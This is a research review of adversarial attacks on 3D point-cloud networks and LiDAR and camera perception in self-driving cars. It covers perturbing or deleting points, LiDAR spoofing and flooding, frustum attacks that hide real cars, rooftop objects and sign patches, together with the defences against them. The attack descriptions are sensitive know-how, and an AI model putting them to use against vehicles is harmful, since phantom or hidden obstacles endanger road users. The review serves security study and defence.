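| Network | Accuracy after 200 random deletions (%) | Accuracy after 200 deletions by saliency (%) |
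|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7 | 44.3 |
| PointNet++ | 88 to 90 | 58.5 |
| DGCNN | 89 to 91 | 64.2 |

With 600 points deleted, PointNet's accuracy stayed above 80% when the choice was random and fell almost to zero when it followed the scores.

Zheng and colleagues also deleted the critical points that supplied the most maxima, which lowered PointNet's accuracy only to 58.1%. This works less well because whether a point is critical depends only on max pooling, while its saliency score also depends on how the classifier uses the feature. In the toy case, p3 is critical because it supplies feature 3, but feature 3 counts against "car", so deleting p3 lowers feature 3 to 0.4 and raises the score to 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.9.

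Deleting the points with the lowest scores raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. This is not a usable defence, because computing the scores requires the correct label.

The accuracy of 44.3% is partly due to real changes in the objects' shapes. The deleted points tend to form clumps, such as the base of a lamp, and the researchers note that people also mistake some of the remaining shapes for other objects. If a lamp without its base looks like something else, PointNet's new label is hardly a mistake. The point sets made to attack PointNet also considerably lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ and DGCNN, which is to be expected if the attack removes parts that any network needs.

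### Fewer points and smoother surfaces

An attack that moves a thousand points is hard to imagine outside a computer. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, therefore add the number of altered points to the loss:

minimise λ₁ · (number of altered points) + λ₂ · D(P, P′) + h(P′)

P is the original cloud, P′ is the altered cloud, and h is zero once the network gives a wrong label. The number of moved points has no useful gradient, so each point gets a switch that can take any value between 0 and 1 during the optimisation. Points whose switch ends at exactly 0 are not moved.

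This attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of ModelNet40 objects by moving 36 points on average, or 3.5% of the cloud. Adding 38 points fooled it on 89.0%. In the same tests, Xiang and colleagues' method moved 967 points and succeeded on 85.9%. Any wrong label counted as a success in these tests, so the rates are not comparable with the targeted ones above. DGCNN was harder to fool, and moving 107 points succeeded on 62.2% of objects.

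The search started from a random selection of points, but about half of the points the attack finally selected were critical points, and 80% were among the five points nearest to a critical point. This fits the idea that critical points are PointNet's weak spots. It would be stronger evidence if a random selection overlapped much less with the critical points, which depends on how many of the 1,024 points are critical.

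Even an attack that alters only a few points can be conspicuous, because a point that leaves the surface stands out from its neighbours. In *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022) keep the points on the surface. They use each point's neighbours to estimate the tangent plane, the plane that touches the surface there, and discard the part of the gradient that would lift the point off it. The point then slides along the surface, and the attack estimates a new plane after every step.

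On an undefended PointNet, the sliding attack succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Xiang and colleagues' older method in 99.9%. When software first deleted points unusually far from their neighbours, the sliding attack still succeeded in 97.4% of cases, but the older one in only 12.0%. The older attack evidently relied on points sticking out from the surface. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sliding method works less well at edges and corners, where a flat plane soon departs from the surface.

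Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, return to altering few points. Their attack, SCP, searches for points that have more effect when moved together than separately. For example, if two points nearly tie for the maximum that max pooling keeps for a feature, moving either one alone barely changes the feature, but moving both lowers it. SCP starts from the 256 points with the largest gradients and chooses among them using second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the effect of moving one point depends on moving another.

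| Points SCP may move | Success on PointNet, ModelNet40 (%) | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 98.0 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 98.7 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 99.2 | 0.009 |
| about 30 | 100 | 0.003 |

Moving two of an object's 1,024 points can change PointNet's label for most objects, but those two have to move much further than thirty would. With no limit on the number of points, SCP moved 34 on average, only slightly fewer than the 36 moved by the 2020 attack, so its main improvements are a 100% success rate and less distortion. SCP also reached 100% on DGCNN by moving 62 points.

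The evidence that cooperation between points explains these results is weaker. The paper defines cooperation with an inequality that is reversed for the convex losses SCP searches for. It also compares two ways of finding cooperating points with each other, but doesn't compare either with simply choosing the points that have the largest gradients.

*TOPO-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these attacks, targets a shape's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and cavities. Its loss includes a term that rewards changes in how long these features persist as one links points over growing distances, and other terms that keep the surface smooth. The attack fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects and on all objects from the real scans of ScanObjectNN. The topological term can't explain much of this success, because the same procedure with only the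 classification loss reached 99.19%.

There is also reason to be cautious about the claim that Topo-ADV is unusually hard to notice. On a measure of how evenly the points are spaced, where lower is better, it scores 0.012 on PointNet, while ten other attacks score between 0.29 and 0.38. Even Xiang and colleagues' attack, which moves the points very little, scores 0.30, so the scores may not all come from the same calculation. On a measure of curvature, an attack from 2024 does better than Topo-ADV, scoring 0.47 against 1.23.

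Comparing Chamfer distances poses a similar problem, because they are meaningful only within one set of tests. Nampoothiry and colleagues give 0.0024 for Topo-ADV and 0.32 for CFG, the attack in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025). In their 2026 paper on transfer, Tang and colleagues measured 0.0036 for CFG, about a ninetieth of that. Papers scale their point clouds differently, and some square the distances or measure them in both directions. Kim and colleagues, for instance, measure in both directions without squaring.

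### Transfer between point networks

All the success rates so far assume the attacker has PointNet's weights. Xiang and colleagues also tested their altered point clouds on other networks. Those networks hardly ever chose the label the attacker wanted, so the table counts any wrong label as a success.

| Attack made on PointNet | PointNet++ (%) | DGCNN (%) | PointNet trained from other starting weights (%) |
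|---|---|---|---|
| Moved points | 3.9 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 8.9 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Added points, Chamfer | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Three clusters | 8.9 | 16.9 | 48.3 |
| Three aeroplanes | 9.6 | 16.5 | 39.2 |

Some of the lowest rates may include objects that the networks would have mislabelled anyway. The last column shows that moved points failed to fool a second PointNet almost as often as they failed to fool PointNet++, so differences in design can't be the main reason for these failures. The attack stops at the smallest change that fools one particular set of weights, and the boundary between classes is somewhere else with another set. Clusters change the point cloud more, and nearly half of them also fooled the second PointNet.

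The points that most affect the score are partly the same across networks. Huang and colleagues ranked the points in each cloud by how strongly sliding them along the surface affects the score. The top 30% for one network shared 75.8% of their points with the top 30% for another, compared with 30% by chance. But the gradients overlapped little between networks.

Huang and colleagues used this agreement to attack networks whose weights they did not have. Their attack uses a substitute DGCNN to rank the points in a cloud. It then slides one point at a time forwards or backwards, and keeps the move if the target network's score for the correct class falls. It fooled PointNet in 99.9% of cases with 30 queries on average, and PointNet++ in 95.8% with 417. Each query requires the network's scores, which an attacker cannot get from a passing car.

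In 2023, Ji and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer without such queries. They created every attack on a substitute PointNet and ran it on eight separately trained networks. The table shows the accuracy of three of these networks under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | PointNet (%) | PointNet++ (%) | DGCNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Xiang and colleagues, moved points | 85.6 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
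| Xiang and colleagues, 100 added points | 71.8 | 72.4 | 83.7 |
| Saliency, 200 removed points | 59.6 | 71.5 | 73.1 |
| Points sliding on the surface | 31.4 | 16.8 | 51.0 |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 34.3 | 15.6 | 19.0 |

All three attacks that move points had the same limit of 0.16, but Xiang and colleagues' method minimizes the change, while PGD searches for the most harmful change within the limit. That probably explains most of the difference in transfer. Ji and colleagues also found that the least noticeable attacks transfer worst. Their eleven attacks don't include random moves of the same size, so it is unclear how much of PGD's effect comes from the amount of disturbance alone.

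Newer attacks are designed to transfer between networks by changing the overall shape instead of individual points. AOF, an attack from 2022, mainly alters the shape's coarse features. According to *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025), AOF transferred from PointNet to PointNet++ in 25.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for Xiang and colleagues' moved points. That paper's own attack, MAT-Adv, operates on the medial axis, a kind of skeleton of the shape. CFG was exceptionally successful against PointConv, another point network, possibly because it has similar weaknesses to PointNet.

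CoSA, the attack that Tang and colleagues proposed in January 2026, goes furthest in this direction. It works in four steps:

1. A network called an autoencoder compresses the cloud into 384 numbers, from which it can rebuild the shape.
2. The attack describes these numbers as a blend of five prototypes, which represent typical shapes of the object's class.
3. It changes the prototypes along only three directions, chosen to make the substitute network fail.
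4. The autoencoder turns the result back into points, and the attack limits how far each coordinate may differ from the original.

On ModelNet40, adversarial point clouds generated using PointNet with a limit of 0.18 fooled three other networks at these rates. PCT is a transformer, and PointMamba processes the points as a sequence.

| Attack | DGCNN (%) | PCT (%) | PointMamba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
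| Xiang and colleagues (2018) | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| AOF (2022) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 36.5 |
| MAT-Adv (2025) | 30.2 | 28.7 | 35.2 |
| CFG (2025) | 39.3 | 30.4 | 50.8 |
| CoSA (2026) | 55.1 | 48.8 | 62.7 |

On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, CoSA's rates were even higher, between 63.6% and 73.6%. An attacker who has only a public PointNet could therefore fool an unfamiliar classifier more than half the time, if they can edit its input.

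CoSA changed the objects more than Xiang and colleagues' attack did, with a Chamfer distance 43 times as large, though half that of CFG. Most of the gain in transfer came from the prototypes. The rate on DGCNN fell to 32.2% without them, and to 52.3% without only the restriction to a few directions. Some of the errors may come from rebuilding the object as a blend of five typical shapes, because the blend already differs somewhat from the original and the paper's breakdown does not include blends without an attack.

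Tang and colleagues compared CoSA with eight other attacks, but not with PGD. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, which set a slightly tighter limit, PGD made DGCNN mislabel at least 79% of the objects it had recognised before the attack. The benchmark's networks were trained without the usual random variations of the data, which may have made them easier to fool. The results therefore don't settle which attack transfers better, but they show that attacks on point clouds don't always transfer poorly.

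### Editing a file and changing an object

Every success rate in this section comes from editing the coordinates of a finished point cloud, and it may be impossible to produce the edited cloud by scanning a real object. A laser scanner measures distance along fixed beams, so changing an object's surface can move a point nearer or further along its beam, but moving it sideways to a chosen spot would require a different beam. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how an attacker could add their single points in the real world. The ModelNet40 clouds also cover an object from all sides, unlike a scan made on a road.

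The software that processes LiDAR points before PointNet is another obstacle to these attacks. Autoware, for example, groups points by distance before it treats them as objects. It might put a cluster of points hovering beside a car in a separate group, so the classifier would never receive the cluster and the car together.

Clustered points are easier to reproduce physically than scattered ones. Covering the base of a lamp has nearly the same effect as deleting its points, if the cover returns no echo. For SCP, Tang and colleagues restricted the attack to neighbouring points, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch, attached it to an object and scanned the object again. PointNet labelled the clean objects correctly and the patched ones wrongly, but the paper shows only examples and gives no success rate.

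## Fooling laser-based detectors in the physical world

An attacker at the roadside can change a point cloud only by influencing what the scanner measures. One way is LiDAR spoofing, or sending extra light into the sensor. A basic scanner can't distinguish its own echo from other light of the same kind. For example, a beam takes 400 nanoseconds to travel to a wall 60 metres away and back. If other light arrives after 40 nanoseconds, the scanner may record a point 6 metres away. The other way is to place an object in the scene that produces a genuine but misleading scan.

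Researchers have tested these attacks on complete detectors. Only some of these detectors contain a PointNet-style encoder, a small network that processes each point separately and then pools the points' features.

| Detector | How it handles the points | PointNet-style encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2.5 and 5.0 | Hand-made features for each cell of an overhead grid | No |
| PIXOR | Overhead grid of occupied cells | No |
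| AVOD | Overhead grid combined with a camera image | No |
| SECOND, Voxel R-CNN | Voxels | Not at the input |
| PointPillars | A small PointNet in every pillar | Yes |
| PointRCNN | PointNet++ on the raw points | Yes |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels combined with PointNet-style groups of points | Yes |
| Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet | PointNets on the points inside a camera box's frustum | Yes |
| EPNet | PointNet++ layers combined with a camera image | Yes |

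A successful attack on a detector without a PointNet encoder is not evidence of a weakness in PointNet. Even when a detector has one, the weakness may be in another part of the detector.

### False echoes against Baidu Apollo

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu's Apollo software report an obstacle just ahead of the car. Apollo's LiDAR detector divided the surroundings into 512 × 512 cells and described each cell by eight hand-designed features, such as the number of points and the height of the highest point. The researchers recorded false points from a real scanner indoors, then merged them into scans Baidu had recorded on roads in California.

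The researchers replayed the false points unchanged, then at 100 different angles around the car, and finally tried 100 random shapes, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. They could reliably produce only about 60 points within a narrow angle, whereas a real car at that distance returns many more points across a wider angle.

They then used Apollo's weights to optimise the points. The optimisation could rotate the recorded set, move it nearer or further away, and stretch its height, in order to minimise:

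Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · M

For every cell, Apollo's network computes objectness, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and positiveness, the confidence of the detection. M is a weight, largest where the attacker wants the obstacle. Ordinary gradient descent got stuck in the loss function's many local minima. Starting the search from many positions raised the average success rate across sets of 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time.

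Part of the explanation is specific to Apollo. Apollo counted 283 points in one false obstacle made from 20 injected points, because it had added ordinary reflections from the road. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the overhead grid, which discards much of the height information. PointPillars passes each point's height to its encoder, so it might not make the same mistake. The study leaves open whether an attacker could keep light on the scanner of a moving car.

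### Cars with too few points

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 sets of optimised points that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN. They also wondered why 60 points had been enough to fool Apollo, when a real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000.

They reasoned that detectors learn to accept cars that return few laser points because many cars in traffic are distant or partly hidden behind others. To test this, they took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a driving dataset, and moved them to between 5 and 8 metres ahead of the scanner, with nothing in front of them. All three detectors still reported every car, and in 99.5% of cases the confidence changed by less than 10%. Cars moved from more than 30 metres away gave much the same result. Yet a real car that close, with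 nothing in front of it, would block most of the beams and so could not return so few points.

An attacker can imitate a hidden or distant car without knowing the detector's weights. With more than 60 false points, this black-box attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors tested: Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN. Most tests were digital, but the researchers also produced two of the shapes with real false echoes in a laboratory and inserted the recordings into KITTI scans. These recordings succeeded in 87.7% of cases on Apollo, 98.1% on PointPillars and 74.9% on PointRCNN. Apollo 5.0 has no PointNet-style encoder, so such an encoder can't be the general cause of the weakness.

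Sun and colleagues proposed two defences based on occlusion, the fact that solid objects block the beams behind them. CARLO checks each box after the detector has drawn it, so it works with any detector. Its faster test looks at the frustum of beams that pass through the box and computes:

g = points behind the box / all points in the frustum

If 2,000 beams point towards a box, a real car might stop 1,900 of them and let 100 through its windows. The share that passes through, g, is then 0.05. If the car consists of 60 false points, the other 1,940 beams hit whatever is behind it, and g is 0.97. Points from the road surface can blur this difference. In unclear cases, CARLO divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and measures what share of them the beams crossed without hitting anything. This second test takes about 100 milliseconds per car, but CARLO runs it so rarely that the average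 is 8.5 milliseconds.

The other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. It first arranges the points from the scanner's viewpoint, so that a partly hidden car appears next to whatever is hiding it. A separate network uses this view to estimate how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the detector receives that estimate along with the point's coordinates. Two earlier designs that combined the scanner's view with an overhead or 3D view were as easy to fool as PointPillars, because the overhead or 3D features dominated the result.

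CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%, and SVF reduced it to 2.3%. SVF also lowered average precision on moderately difficult cars, from 76.9% to 74.1% for PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% for PointRCNN. Adaptive attacks failed against both defences, but these attacks could only rotate and shift a whole set of points. Sun and colleagues concede that a detector could not recognise a fake made of about 1,500 well-placed points.

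### The frustum attack

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found two weaknesses in the CARLO defence. Fewer beams reach a distant object, so a sparse fake 30 metres away looks much like a real car, and CARLO hardly reduced the attack's success there. An attacker can also use CARLO to hide a real car by placing false points behind it. Beams then seem to have passed through the car, so CARLO deletes its box. With 200 false points, this worked more than 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away.

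In further tests, adding a camera usually helped against a fake car on an empty stretch of road. Such attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time on Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, because the camera image showed no car there. EPNet was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

The frustum attack gets around this check by placing the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, since a camera box gives no distance. A car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away fills the same angle as an object 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres, so a cluster of points 7 metres behind the car is consistent with the image. In one example, Frustum PointNet, which outputs one 3D box per camera box, drew its box around 20 randomly scattered false points at that position and missed the real car, which had 238 points.

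Hallyburton and colleagues used KITTI data to simulate more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, and tested Apollo separately in a driving simulator. The eight systems cover six architectures. The last column shows how many successful frustum attacks still worked after CARLO checked the bounding boxes.

| Architecture | Detector | Fake on an empty road | Frustum attacks that survived CARLO (%) |
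|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only, pillars or voxels | PointPillars | Succeeds at close range | 100 |
| LiDAR only, raw points | PointRCNN | Succeeds at close range | 99.9 |
| LiDAR only, overhead grid | PIXOR | Succeeds at close range | 92.3 |
| Camera boxes select the points | Frustum PointNet | Rarely succeeds | 99.8 |
| Camera boxes select the points | Frustum ConvNet | Rarely succeeds | 100 |
| Camera and LiDAR features combined | AVOD | Rarely succeeds | 100 |
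| Camera and LiDAR features combined | EPNet | Often succeeds | 99.9 |
| Separate detections combined | Apollo | – | – |

Nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away gave the attacker an opportunity to create a false object with each of the seven detectors. Against most detectors, the attack needed fewer than 20 points on average. At 35 metres, the attack could also hide about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet. In the simulator, Apollo reported a false object and braked.

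These figures are a best case for the attacker because they count a car as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points worked, and a roadside attacker wouldn't know in advance which one to use. In a physical test, the researchers moved a false cluster back and forth behind a real car, but the scanner under attack stood still.

CARLO fails against this attack because the real car already blocks the beams. In the test of the defences, the false points were 5 to 16 metres behind the car, where few beams arrive, so there were few points behind the fake object to reveal that it was fake. SVF did little better, and 90.3% of the attacks on its version of PointPillars still worked, because the false points are exactly where a vehicle should be from the scanner's viewpoint.

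Whether a second sensor helps therefore depends on how the software combines the evidence. If the software accepts an object only when both the camera and the LiDAR detect it, it will reject a fake on an empty road but may lose a real pedestrian whom one sensor misses. If detection by either sensor is enough, it will keep both the pedestrian and the fake. A frustum attack can pass both rules because both sensors detect something in the same direction and only the LiDAR measures its distance. Radar or another independent distance measurement might reveal that the distance is false, although the study didn't test this.

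Fusion also helps less when one sensor has most of the influence. *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks spread through driving software, traces how LiDAR removal attacks lead to missed objects in systems where LiDAR dominates the fusion. Autoware's default setup uses cameras only for traffic lights, so it can't use camera images to reject a false car detected by LiDAR.

### Objects that hide a car

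Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hides a car when placed on its roof. They started with a virtual sphere, deformed it within a space about 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high, and computed where a scanner's beams would hit it. They inserted the resulting points above cars in KITTI scans and searched for a single shape that would work on all of them. The shape minimises the sum over all candidate boxes near the car of:

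−IoU · log(1 − s)

Here s is a box's confidence, and IoU measures how much that box overlaps the car's true box. Lowering the confidence of a well-fitting box therefore counts most. A penalty also keeps the surface smooth. Some detectors provide no usable gradient, so for the comparison the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which tries random variations of the shape and keeps the best.

| Detector | PointNet-style encoder | Cars hidden by an object made for this detector (%) | Cars hidden by an object made for PIXOR (%) |
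|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | No | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| PIXOR, density version | No | 80.9 | 66.0 |
| PointPillars | Yes | 57.5 | 8.2 |
| PointRCNN | Yes | 32.3 | 20.1 |

The density version of PIXOR records how densely points fill each cell, instead of only whether the cell is occupied. A detector may still have drawn a box for some of the "hidden" cars in the table, because a car counted as detected only if a box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7.

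Tu and colleagues also gave PIXOR the PointNet-style encoder from PointPillars and left the rest of the network unchanged. This change made the detector much harder to fool. It is only one comparison, but among these physical-style attacks it is the most direct evidence of how the encoder affects robustness. PointRCNN was especially robust at close range, probably because it proposes a box for every point, and a nearby car has many points.

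Ordinary rooftop cargo can also hide cars from PIXOR. An unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars, and a canoe hid 26.9%. Moving points on their surfaces by up to 3 centimetres raised these figures to 68.6% and 59.5%. Training PIXOR on cars with random objects on their roofs reduced the original attack's success rate from 77.3% to 14.4%, even with a new shape optimised against the retrained network. PIXOR's accuracy on ordinary scans did not fall.

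All of these tests were simulated. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined such attacks because few earlier studies had shared their code or setups. They rebuilt Tu and colleagues' method and compared it with their own and with a plain sphere on the roof. They defined success as the relative loss of mAP, so a drop from 80 to 60 counts as 25%. The table shows the results on KITTI, with the boxes compared from above.

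| Detector | Plain sphere (%) | Tu and colleagues' method (%) | Cheng and colleagues' method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| PointRCNN | 10.2 | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5 | 2.3 | 14.0 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| SECOND | 1.3 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

The re-examination confirmed that an optimised object on the roof can make detectors less accurate, but the effect looks much weaker than in the 2020 study. The two studies measure success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a detector that missed more than half the cars it used to find would normally lose much more than 12% of its mAP.

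The plain sphere is an important control because any large object on a roof is unusual. On artificial scans from the driving simulator CARLA, the sphere reduced SECOND's mAP by 43.9%, while Cheng and colleagues' optimised shape reduced it by 43.0%. The sphere was also slightly more effective against PV-RCNN and about as effective against Voxel R-CNN. Optimisation clearly helped against PointRCNN, where it increased the reduction in mAP from 33.5% to between 41.8% and 46.0%, depending on the loss function.

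In simulated traffic scenes, optimising the shape also strengthened the attack on PointPillars. When the scanner's car followed another vehicle, mAP was 0.67 with an empty roof, 0.56 with the sphere and 0.37 with the optimised shape. With noise added to the scans, the sphere alone reduced mAP from 0.70 to 0.37.

Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one of their objects, put it on a small car and showed that it worked against a real scanner. This shows that the attack can work outside a simulation, but not how often. In their evaluation, they also ignored how strongly surfaces reflect laser light, which real detectors often take into account.

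A mirror doesn't need a complicated shape to mislead a laser scanner. If a beam hits a mirror 10 metres away and travels another 8 metres to a wall, the scanner records the wall as a point 18 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The mirror's own surface may be missing from the scan. The error arises in the sensor, so it doesn't depend on a PointNet-style encoder. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested mirrors on real vehicles, but only at low speed, in clear, dry weather and with one family of spinning scanners.

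### Newer scanners and faster cars

The spoofing studies described so far used the same older scanner model. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine scanners and three types of detector. Many newer scanners randomly vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it hard to place a false point at a chosen distance. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which gives the pulses a recognisable pattern that helps the scanner reject light from other sources. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop scanners from interfering with one another. None of the eight newer models allowed the precise control over false points that earlier attacks assumed.

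Kim and Kaur report that, even with random timing, existing attacks succeeded more than 35% of the time on industry-grade detectors. The larger problem is removal, in which an attacker floods the sensor with light so that real echoes are lost. Removal doesn't require precise timing, and it works before any network runs. The detector's design therefore offers little protection, because neither PointPillars nor a detector without a PointNet-style encoder can recognise a pedestrian whose points never reach it.

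Evidence for attacks on moving targets was weak for a long time. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a test in which the attacker's and victim's vehicles drove at similar speeds, so the distance between them hardly changed. In the other tests with moving targets, the victim drove at 5 km/h or less.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. The removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the paper gives as the car's braking distance. A version designed for scanners with pulse fingerprinting succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. On three commercial scanners, that version removed over 96% of the points in the attacked area.

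The researchers also injected more than 1,000 false points at 60 km/h, although this attack requires an older scanner with a predictable pattern. Sun and colleagues had designed CARLO and SVF for attackers limited to 200 points, and had said that a fake might become indistinguishable from a real car at about 1,500. The margin these defences relied on has therefore shrunk considerably, at least for older scanners.

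In a separate test, Sato and colleagues used the removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware.ai, an older generation of Autoware, at 5 km/h on a private road. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized obstacle. The attack has worked on a fast car too, but the published tests do not include a fast car driven by software. The setup also assumed a straight, flat road and a known scanner height.

Work from 2026 suggests that false objects are becoming harder to create, while attacks that remove real objects remain a threat. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) uses false points to mislead a vehicle's localization rather than its object detector, and the paper predicts that scanners with random pulse timing will block the attack. Flooding, by contrast, leaves a point cloud close to random noise. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026),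 the points alone no longer contain enough information to recover the scene, so its method uses the full light signal the sensor received.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adaptive flooding attacks still work on scanners that fingerprint their pulses by timing alone. It presents a sensor chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot, so even an attacker who knows how the defence works can't predict which echoes the chip will accept.

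## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack can hide a stop sign from YOLO in 90% of video frames and the car may still stop, because other software between the detector and the brakes tracks objects, compares sensor readings and selects the objects relevant to driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites an earlier finding that an attack can cause more than 70% misdetection and still have no effect on a complete driving system.

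The test vehicles were small robot cars with almost nothing between perception and steering. Each had one camera and a network that turned every image directly into a point to steer towards. False lane lines from a projector pulled the steering far from its normal course. An attacker would face more obstacles with a full-sized self-driving car.

### What else has to go wrong

*SoK*, the 2025 review of how sensor attacks spread through driving software, uses 121 papers to identify which errors reach the planner. The table summarises the review's conditions for this to happen with the errors most relevant to YOLO.

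| Error | What else has to be true | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby object goes undetected | The detector misses it in nearly every frame, and no other sensor reports it | Collision |
| A false object appears | It is close ahead and lasts for several frames, and no other sensor overrules it | Braking |
| A moving object appears in the wrong place | The error lasts for several frames, and no other sensor corrects it | Wrong predicted path, then braking or a collision |
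| A traffic sign is missing or has the wrong label | The map has no record of the sign, and the sign matters in that situation | Broken traffic rule |
| Detections arrive late | The vehicles' speeds leave too little time to react | Collision |

These conditions are expert judgements, not measurements. Two specialists traced each attack separately and then resolved their disagreements. Little measured evidence exists for most attacks, because researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization against software that combines several sensors.

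Whether a wrong detection leads to a wrong manoeuvre also depends on details of the software. Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may skip the prediction if the object moves too slowly. One published attack relied on small errors in the detected position of a parked car causing a large prediction error. Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car, so the attack would have no prediction to distort.

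Software that runs after the detector can also make an error worse. In an experiment on recorded driving data, *SoK* switched a nearby car's label from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and half a second later it deleted the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the software had no prediction for a vehicle that the detector was still detecting. The experiment changed the labels in software, without an adversarial patch, and another tracker might cope better. Still, it shows how a mislabelling attack could have some of the effect of a hiding attack.

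### Six patterns on four production cars

Few researchers have tested their attacks on cars that people can buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists two earlier tests of hiding or appearing attacks, each on a single car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four of these five cars, all from 2023 or 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The paper calls the four C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers.

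Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already fooled unfamiliar detectors in physical tests. These were the sign attacks by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the original code was public, so Wang's team rebuilt each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign.

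C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. Testing six patterns on each of these five recognition functions gives 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car across the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h) and starting about 50 metres from the sign. They repeated every test three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

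| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper (%) | Functions fooled, pattern made on YOLOv5 | Functions fooled, pattern made on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, but C2 recognised every altered speed limit sign. The attack with the best published transfer rate did not work on any of the cars.

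With only three runs per combination, the 100% on C2 and the zeros elsewhere are rough figures. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs in one case out of eight, and an attack that works 20% of the time would fail in all three about half the time. Still, 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt that these attacks transfer poorly to commercial cars. Part of the gap between these results and those in the original papers comes from the measure, because the original papers mostly counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

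The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. The tests recorded only what the car displayed, not whether it braked.

### How cars remember signs

One reason for the low success rate may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time and dropped it only after passing the spot, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. C1 showed no such memory.

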